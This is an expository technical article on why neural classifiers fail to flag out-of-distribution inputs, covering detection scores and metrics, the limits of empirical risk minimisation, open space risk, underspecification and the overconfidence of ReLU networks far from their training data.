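# Why neural classifiers fail to flag outliers, and the role of empirical risk minimisation

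## What counts as an outlier, and how detection is measured

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes after training on labelled examples. The list normally has no entry for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. It has to output cat or dog, and its confidence may be high if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs.

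Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to flag outliers instead of labelling them. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Developers who use it usually assume that later inputs will be drawn independently from the same distribution as those examples (the i.i.d. assumption), and OOD inputs violate that assumption. Examples include a selfie uploaded to a food classifier and an object on the road that was absent from a driving system's training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use both cases to argue that a system should reject what it cannot classify or hand it to a person.

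### From input to probabilities

Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn an input into a vector of numbers $h$, its features. The final layer computes $z = Wh + b$, where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ hold learned weights. The result is one score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

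Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and an image yields logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The predicted class is cat, and 0.936 is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so they cannot all be low. With two classes, the confidence, meaning the higher probability, is at least 0.5 for any image. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10, 7 and 6 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0.

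The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p_y$ for an example whose correct class is $y$. The loss is 0.07 if the image above shows a cat and 3.07 if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

### Outliers, novelties and corruptions

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution when it comes from any other. An outlier is an input that the classifier should flag instead of classifying. A novelty, such as the airplane, is an outlier whose class was absent from training. A corruption is a change, such as noise, blur or fog, that degrades an input without changing its correct label. For example, the correct label for a cat in fog is still "cat".

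Two kinds of distribution shift underlie these cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the distribution of labels for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Its examples include a vision model trained on daytime images but used at night, and a camera that begins to produce blurred pictures. Semantic shift is the appearance of new classes.

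Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on what the classifier is for. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the correct label is still "dog". *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector that combines several classifiers, follows the same rule. Strictly speaking, a blurred photograph does come from a different distribution, so the rule is a convention about which inputs to flag. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may have to refuse any scan that departs from its training data.

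Researchers also sort outliers by how closely they resemble the training data. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022), near outliers differ from the training data only in their classes, while far outliers also differ obviously in style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, are near outliers, and handwritten digits and close-ups of textures are far outliers. Near outliers tend to be harder to detect. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) plotted the networks' internal representations and found that near outliers lay closer to the clusters of the known classes than far outliers did.

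The boundary between near and far outliers is loose, though. Because ImageNet has 1,000 very diverse classes, Zhang and colleagues could not sort its outliers by meaning. They sorted them by how well existing detectors performed, so near outliers on that benchmark are harder by construction. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured distances with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. The same set of house-number photographs was at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 and far from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs.

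### The same words in neighbouring fields

Several research communities study versions of this problem but use its terms differently. Yang and colleagues illustrate the differences with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In anomaly detection, a researcher might declare one digit normal and treat the other nine as anomalies. The detector does not have to tell kinds of normal input apart. An anomaly can also be a covariate change, such as a defect on a manufactured part. Novelty detection is often the same task under another name, but its researchers are more interested in learning from new classes than in guarding against them.

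An open-set recognition system must classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. For example, it might have to classify six digits correctly and reject the other four. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has the same two aims, but its benchmarks usually take the outliers from a different dataset. OOD detectors can also use extra outlier data during training, which is discouraged in open-set recognition.

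"Outlier detection" also has an older, narrower meaning, in which the analyst receives a whole collection at once, with no separate training stage, and picks out the members that do not fit. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, quote a 1969 definition by which outliers "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample", and point out that "markedly" needs a measure. An outlier in this sense need not indicate a distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare traffic sign that occurs in only a few training images but still belongs to the training distribution, so the classifier ought to label it. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market would fall outside that distribution.

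### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Since nobody can list the outliers in advance, developers commonly set the threshold using only normal data, at a level that accepts, say, 95% of it.

Three scores recur throughout the literature:

- Softmax confidence is $\max_k p_k$. A low value suggests an outlier.
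- The energy score is $E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A high value suggests an outlier.
- Mahalanobis distance uses features. For each class $c$ it takes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and computes $\min_c (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$. A large value means that the input lies far from every class.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the distance score, in a version that combines several layers of the network. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score because softmax discards the overall size of the logits. In the example above, logits of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07, while 10, 7 and 6 have an energy of −10.07, although the softmax confidence is identical. In a real case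 from the 2020 paper, the same network gave a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two metrics measure how well a score separates outliers from normal inputs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random normal input. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

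For example, a detector might score twenty normal images and five outliers by their softmax confidence. Ten of the normal images have a confidence of 0.99, nine have 0.80 and one has 0.55. The outliers have confidences of 0.95, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. That makes 100 pairs of one outlier and one normal image. The outlier at 0.95 ranks below ten normal images, the one at 0.60 ranks below nineteen, and the other three rank below all twenty. The detector therefore orders 10 + 19 + 60 = 89 pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.80 accepts nineteen of the twenty normal images, which is 95%. It also accepts one of the five outliers, so the FPR95 is 20%.

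The two measures can rank detectors differently, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and FPR95 uses only one. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as outliers, FPR95 improved from 48% to 36% but AUROC worsened slightly, from 0.92 to 0.91. The meaning of FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention.

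Neither figure reflects how rare outliers are. If the detector from the example processes 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers, it catches 80 of them but also flags 4,995 normal inputs. Fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags are outliers.

### The 2016 baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), made softmax confidence the standard point of comparison. They tested whether ordinary image, text and speech classifiers are less confident on mistakes and outliers. Confidence was unreliable as a literal probability. The CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 80% confidence on the images it misclassified, and an MNIST classifier averaged 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between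 probabilities.

Confidence on correct answers was usually higher still, however, and a detector needs only the ranking. For separating mistakes from correct answers the AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. For inputs from other sources the results varied much more:

| Training data | Inputs from elsewhere | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |
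| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 65% | 0.75 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblog text | 93% | 0.61 |

The last row comes from a network that labels words by part of speech. Its labels still apply to words from weblogs, so this is covariate shift, and a low AUROC is less alarming here than it would be for new classes.

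The speech experiments suggest that softmax confidence responds more to how hard an input is to classify than to how unusual it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed background noise from streets, trains and restaurants into recordings. One speech recogniser made more than twice as many errors on the noisy versions, and its softmax confidence separated noisy from clean recordings almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 and above. A different network had nearly the same error rate on distorted speech (30.4% on average) as on the clean test set (29.7%), and its AUROC fell as low as 0.68 for restaurant noise.

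Later work on larger benchmarks found that the failure is partial and uneven. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores are still best at detecting a classifier's own mistakes, while the best score for detecting outliers depends on the network and on how distant the outliers are. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 for softmax confidence on near outliers and 0.85 on far ones. Energy scored 0.76 on near outliers and 0.89 on far ones, while Mahalanobis distance was close to guessing on near outliers, at 0.55. Far outliers are usually easier to detect, but with CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, softmax confidence reached 0.80 on near outliers and 0.78 on far ones. A detector with an AUROC in this range can still miss most outliers. Across 14 models with ImageNet as the normal data, Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits,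 including softmax confidence and energy, had an average FPR95 above 60%.

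## What empirical risk minimisation guarantees and what it leaves open

Softmax confidence, energy and feature distances are all computed from a network trained only to classify, so their behaviour on an outlier depends on what that training controls.

Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes learning with three components. A generator produces inputs $x$ independently from a fixed but unknown distribution $P(x)$. A supervisor, such as a person who labels photographs, returns a label $y$ for each input according to a fixed conditional distribution $P(y \mid x)$. A learning machine offers a set of functions $f(x,w)$, one for each setting $w$ of its weights. The true risk of a setting is its expected loss:

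$$R(w) = \int L(y, f(x,w))\, dP(x,y), \qquad P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

If the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the true risk is simply the probability of an error. Nobody can compute it, because $P$ is unknown. ERM instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i,w))$$

The i.i.d. assumption connects the empirical risk $\hat R(w)$ to the true risk $R(w)$. If every example comes from $P$, the expected loss on each one is $R(w)$, so for fixed weights the average loss is an unbiased estimate of the true risk. Because the examples are independent, chance deviations average out as $n$ grows. The true risk is defined over $P$, however. If later inputs come from another distribution $Q$, the relevant risk is the expected loss under $Q$, and $\hat R$ estimates it only under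 some further assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related. Bounds for learning across two distributions add a term for the difference between them.

### The guarantee on held-out data

The simplest guarantee concerns a classifier that its developers have finished training and now test on $n$ fresh examples. For any loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\left(|\hat R - R| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

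Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(40)/2n}$. With 10,000 test examples, this is 0.0136. A classifier with a measured error of 5% therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The bound holds for any distribution and any classifier, however large the network. It is conservative, since a normal approximation for an error rate near 5% gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.4.

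However, the classifier must not depend on the test examples. *Generalization in Classification*, part of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, warns about testing many models on the same data. If developers fix 20 classifiers in advance, the margin that covers all of them at once grows only to 1.8 points. No such simple correction exists if they design each new model after seeing how the last one scored. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on, and lists overfitting to benchmarks among its problems.

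Showing that training error approximates true error takes a stronger argument, because ERM selects the weights that fit the training examples. Vapnik's argument uses uniform convergence, meaning that the empirical risk approaches the true risk for all available functions at once as the training set grows. The rate depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the functions can divide into two classes in every possible way. A linear rule on inputs of 100 numbers has a VC dimension of 101. With 10,000 training examples, Vapnik's bound allows its true error to be as much as 25 percentage points above its training error. Such bounds are far looser for deep networks. According to Dive into Deep Learning, they can require trillions of examples where thousands are enough in practice, so developers mostly rely on held-out tests.

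### Classifiers that differ only outside the support

The support of $P$ is the region of input space where it puts probability. Suppose the support consists of photographs of cats and dogs, and two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, give identical outputs throughout it. On a photograph of an airplane, $f$ gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, while $g$ gives "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each. The two classifiers still have the same risk, because risk is the expected loss under $P$ and the airplane photograph lies outside its support.

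1. The difference in true risk is $\int [L(y,f(x)) - L(y,g(x))]\,dP(x,y)$. Inside the support the bracket is zero, and outside it $P$ puts no probability, so the integral is zero.
2. All training examples come from the support. The two classifiers therefore have the same empirical risk too, for a thousand examples or a billion.
3. Held-out examples come from the same distribution, so testing gives both the same score.

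Minimising the risk thus does not favour $g$ over $f$, and more data of the same kind does not change this. The architecture limits which functions a network can compute, and the initial weights and the optimiser determine which of those with equally low risk it reaches.

A quantitative form of the argument holds even if real distributions have no sharp edge. Sensor noise alone could give almost any image some tiny probability, which would make the support the whole input space. But if $f$ and $g$ disagree only in a region $A$, their error rates differ by at most $P(A)$. Suppose $P(A)$ is one in a million. Then a test set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing even one input from $A$, and a classifier that is wrong everywhere in $A$ loses at most 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy.

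### What cross-entropy fits

There is a second gap, which would remain even if training found the best possible solution. Write $q(x)$ for the network's class probabilities and $p(\cdot \mid x)$ for the true ones. The expected cross-entropy splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_y(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(x)\big)\right]$$

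The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the label is once the input is known, and the network cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero exactly when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The ideal classifier therefore outputs $p(y \mid x)$. The input distribution $p(x)$ matters only as a weight, making errors on common inputs count more than errors on rare ones.

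Even a perfect classifier can give no indication of how unusual an input is. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the probability density at one image is 0.2 among cats and 0.002 among dogs. The probability of "cat" is then 0.2/0.202, or 0.99. At a second image, both densities are a hundred million times smaller, but their ratio is the same, so the probability of "cat" is still 0.99. A model of $p(x)$ would distinguish the two images, but softmax confidence is the same for both. Where both densities are zero, $p(y \mid x)$ is undefined (0/0), but the network still outputs a number.

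That number is always a probability for a known class, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs receive a low probability for every class, so a threshold on probability misses most of them. In their examples, an ImageNet network labels a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark. They also point to artificial "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular to a person but receive high confidence. In their view, rejecting uncertain predictions, as a confidence threshold does, is a different task from rejecting unknown classes. Boult and other colleagues later summarised this as "uncertain is not unknown" in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019).

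Adding an "other" class lets the network reject inputs, but developers can train that class only on examples they have thought to collect. Bendale and Boult call these known unknowns and argue that no training set can cover the unknown unknowns. The support argument also applies to the enlarged classifier. $P$ now includes the collected outliers, but the risk still doesn't constrain the classifier's output on inputs outside the support of $P$.

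### The closed-set assumption and open space risk

In computer vision this problem has an older name. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, observed that almost all experiments with recognition systems assumed a closed set, in which every class that appears in testing was already known in training. They proposed a measure of how far a task departs from that assumption:

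$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The target classes are those the system has to identify. Suppose a system trains on ten classes and has to identify those ten. If no other classes appear in use, the openness is 0%. If 100 classes appear in total, the openness is $1 - \sqrt{20/110}$, or 57%.

The main example is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a plane placed as far as possible from the nearest examples of both. If it is trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds, it labels everything on one side of the plane "dog", however far it is from the plane. A raccoon may fall on that side, far from any dog in the training data. The wide margin separates the known classes but does not limit how far a label extends in other directions.

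Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the training data open space. They define open space risk as the share of the positively labelled region that lies in it:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the system recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and the positive training examples.

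Two rules can have the same empirical risk but very different open space risk. Suppose that some measurement lies between 4 and 6 for every dog in the training data and below 3 for every other animal. Let open space begin at a distance of 1 from the dogs' range, and let the ball extend up to 100. The rules "dog above 3.5" and "dog between 3.5 and 8" both make no training errors, so their empirical risk is zero. The first rule labels a stretch of length 96.5 as dog, of which 93 is open space, so its open space risk is 0.96. The second labels a stretch of length 4.5 as dog, of which 1 is open space, so its open space risk is 0.22.

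The proposal is to minimise $R_O(f) + \lambda \hat R(f)$, the sum of the two risks, where the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The added term, $R_O(f)$, makes the cautious rule preferable under this objective. It rests on an assumption rather than on data, namely that labels are less trustworthy far from known examples, and someone has to decide what "far" means. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as one possibility among several. Bendale and Boult note that the definition doesn't specify which distance to use or the space in which to measure it, and they argue for using a network's internal representations instead of pixels. Their method, OpenMax, compares an input's class scores with the average scores of correctly classified training images and moves probability to an "unknown" class when the two are far apart. They concede that an unfamiliar kind of shark may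 still be too close to a known one for this to work.

### How far a test score carries

Suppose a classifier has a test error of 5%, and one input in ten that it meets in use belongs to no known class. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the risk of such a mixture as

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of foreign inputs, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the risk on normal inputs, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the risk on foreign ones. With error rates as risks, a foreign input counts as an error unless the system flags it. The normal inputs contribute 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. The foreign inputs contribute anything from nothing to 10%, so the total error lies between 4.5% and 14.5%. The test set contains no foreign inputs and therefore no information about where in that range the system falls. A larger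 test set would pin down the 5% more precisely and leave the ten-point gap as wide as before.

A classifier with no means of rejecting inputs is always at the top of the range, because every label it gives a foreign input is wrong. Reaching the bottom would take a detector that flags every foreign input and never flags a normal one that the classifier gets right. Real detectors are well short of that. Take a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs and lets through 60% of foreign ones, which is close to the average that Li and colleagues measured for logit-based scores on ImageNet. The foreign inputs now contribute 6%. The error on normal inputs is 5% if the detector flags exactly the ones that the classifier would have got wrong, and 10% if it flags only ones that the classifier would have got right. The total is between 10.5% and 15%, so adding the detector could even raise the error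 slightly. (This treats a false alarm as being as costly as a missed outlier, which in many applications it is not.)

Developers rarely know $\alpha$, the share of foreign inputs, in advance either. The range is 4.95% to 5.95% when $\alpha$ is 1%, and 2.5% to 52.5% when it is 50%.

### Underspecification

The support argument shows that equally accurate classifiers can differ outside the support of the training distribution, but in principle training might always arrive at nearly the same classifier. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

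Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. The forecast therefore depends on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure.

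D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets such things as the initial weights. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on corrupted ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

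| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its rank on corrupted ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Similarly, ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

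Some classifiers fail because the wrong feature predicts the label in their training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the label in that dataset, so we would expect every well-trained copy to use it. When identically trained copies instead fail to different degrees, the training data did not determine how badly they would fail.

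These experiments are limited as evidence about outliers. The stress tests used known classes with correct labels, so they measured accuracy under covariate shift, not whether a model would flag a novelty. Changing the seed also had little effect compared with the shared drop in accuracy, since all the ResNet-50 copies lost over 50 points on pixelated images and differed from one another by only a few. Architecture and prior training had a much larger effect than the seed in the BiT results. D'Amour and colleagues call retraining with new seeds a conservative probe because it produces only some of the equally accurate models.

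Later research has mostly accepted the finding and worked on its consequences. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to an existing estimate of how often medical-imaging papers wrongly declare a new model better. The original estimate put the probability of a false claim above 5% in 86% of classification papers, and with seed variation included, a sound claim needs more evidence. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) addresses the problem in a study of prostate cancer and describes another way to detect underspecification, which compares the explanations generated by models from the same pipeline. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) looks for a remedy that can be applied while the model is in use.

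### Whether a good inductive bias fills the gap

Every architecture and optimiser has an inductive bias, a tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. To some extent, this bias leads to sensible behaviour on outliers even though the training objective does not reward it. Nobody trained Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks to be less confident on foreign inputs, yet softmax confidence ranked most of those inputs correctly. BiT also kept far more of its accuracy under corruption than ResNet-50 did.

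But the biases that researchers have identified mostly concern simplicity. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) lists several that come with gradient descent, including tendencies towards sparse solutions, small weights and wide margins. A simple continuation of the training data can be confidently wrong, as an example from *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) shows. Three voters each vote +1 or −1, and a model has to learn which side has the majority. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. Two formulas then fit every training example perfectly:

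$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$$

The first formula is the true majority. The second is simpler in that it multiplies at most two votes together, and the 2023 paper proves that certain models are biased towards such lower-degree solutions. If voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, the true majority is −1, but the second formula gives +1.

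Models with different inductive biases can fit the same training data but differ in their confidence far from it. A model that sums bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples gives every class a score near zero far from them, so its softmax probabilities become nearly uniform. In a ReLU network, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs, the class scores instead continue to change linearly, and confidence usually grows with distance.

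A developer who relies on inductive bias also needs to check it. Held-out data from the training distribution cannot do this, for the same reason that they cannot separate $f$ from $g$. Testing on outliers can, but only for the kinds of outlier tested. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only under conditions on both the distributions and the available functions, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Since $f$ and $g$ have the same risk, caution outside the support need not reduce accuracy inside it. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that better inductive biases need not reduce performance on held-out data.

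## How confidence behaves far from the training data

Confidence grows with distance in a ReLU network because the class scores are linear over large regions of the input space. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, all the layers together amount to a single affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

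$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class $k$, and $a$ is a vector of constants. Each on-off pattern of the hidden units has its own region of input space, with flat boundaries and its own $V$ and $a$, so the function is piecewise affine. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual pooling layers preserve this property, so many image classifiers have it too.

### The far-away theorem

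*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's softmax confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin.

1. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again. The ray must therefore end in one region and stay there.
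2. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + a_k - a_j$, which changes linearly with $\alpha$.
3. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually leads every other class by as much as one likes. Its probability is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of $e^{-\text{gap}}$ over the other classes, and that sum shrinks to zero.

The theorem requires that $V$ has no two identical rows. If the two leading classes had the same row, the gap between them would stay constant. Even with distinct rows, two classes can tie exactly in some directions, but these make up a negligible share of all directions.

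A network with one input $x$, one hidden unit $h = \max(0, x)$ and logits $h$ and $-h$ illustrates both the rule and the exception. For positive $x$, the logit gap is $2x$, so the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. The confidence is 0.88 at $x=1$, 0.998 at $x=3$ and within about two billionths of 1 at $x=10$. If the training data all lie between −1 and 1, the confidence is much higher at $x=10$ than on any training example. For negative $x$, the hidden unit is off, the two rows are identical (both zero), and the confidence is 0.5 at any distance. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and they know of no way to enforce them in training.

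Confidence can dip where the ray crosses a boundary between two classes, and the theorem gives no distance at which the last region begins.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant $T$ after training. With $T = 10$, the gap in the example becomes $0.2x$ and the confidence at $x=10$ falls to 0.88, but at $x=100$ it is only about two billionths below 1. Raising the temperature to any finite value makes confidence approach 1 more slowly with distance, but the limit is still 1. With two classes, temperature scaling also doesn't change how a confidence-based detector ranks inputs, because confidence still increases with the size of the gap.

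The energy score has the same weakness. When the leading logit grows without limit, the energy falls without limit, even though low energy is supposed to indicate a normal input. Mahalanobis distance does better on these rays. The features are also affine in the last region, so unless they stop changing, their squared distance from every class mean grows roughly as $\alpha^2$.

Smooth activation functions do not necessarily avoid the problem. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to compute $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Its output grew linearly on both sides, reaching about 1,100 at $x=200$ and 1,180 at $x=-200$, because some units become linear on the right and others on the left. Of 15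 such networks, 14 did this. In the other, every input weight was positive, so all the units went flat on the left, much like the single unit in the example above. These networks predicted a number instead of a class, but similar linear growth in a classifier's logits would drive its confidence to 1.

### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network is the model mentioned earlier that sums bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples $x_l$. Its score for class $k$ is

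$$f_k(x) = \sum_l c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Training sets the weights $c_{kl}$. A larger $\gamma$ makes the bell-shaped functions narrower. Far from the data, the classifier assigns each of the $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$.

Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all examples, and let $C$ be the largest such sum. Every class probability is then within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

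$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{C}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $C = 20$, both probabilities are within 0.01 of 0.5 at any distance above 2.63. The ReLU theorem gives no comparable formula because the position of the last region depends on all the network's weights.

### Ensembles, dropout and other measures of uncertainty

Instead of relying on one network's confidence, developers can train several networks and check whether they agree. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper variant that repeats a prediction with different hidden units switched off at random. Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits* (2021), extended the analysis to such methods. They studied four measures of uncertainty:

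- the maximum softmax probability;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities;
- the mutual information between the label and the network weights, which is high when the individual networks are confident but disagree.

All four converge to fixed values as a single feature of the input grows without limit. The proof assumes that the matrix $V$ in each network's last region contains no zeros. Every logit then goes to plus or minus infinity as the feature grows, and each network's probabilities converge, as does anything computed from them.

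Uncertainty that stays constant far from the data can still be high. Suppose that three of five networks are certain of "cat" there and two are certain of "dog". The averaged probabilities then stay at 0.6 and 0.4 at any greater distance, and the disagreement could still trigger a warning. If all five are certain of "cat", the average is 1 and there is no disagreement to detect. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably identify outliers, but the theorem establishes only that uncertainty stops responding to distance, so a particular ensemble's uncertainty might still settle at a level high enough to flag them. In their plots for a toy dataset with two features, an ensemble whose training encouraged diversity had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary ensemble.

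Growth in one feature is a more realistic case than growth in all of them. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a time. Only the time increases, so the first layer can absorb the scan as a constant, and the original theorem applies to the rest. The paper reports that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour within a few years of the last observations.

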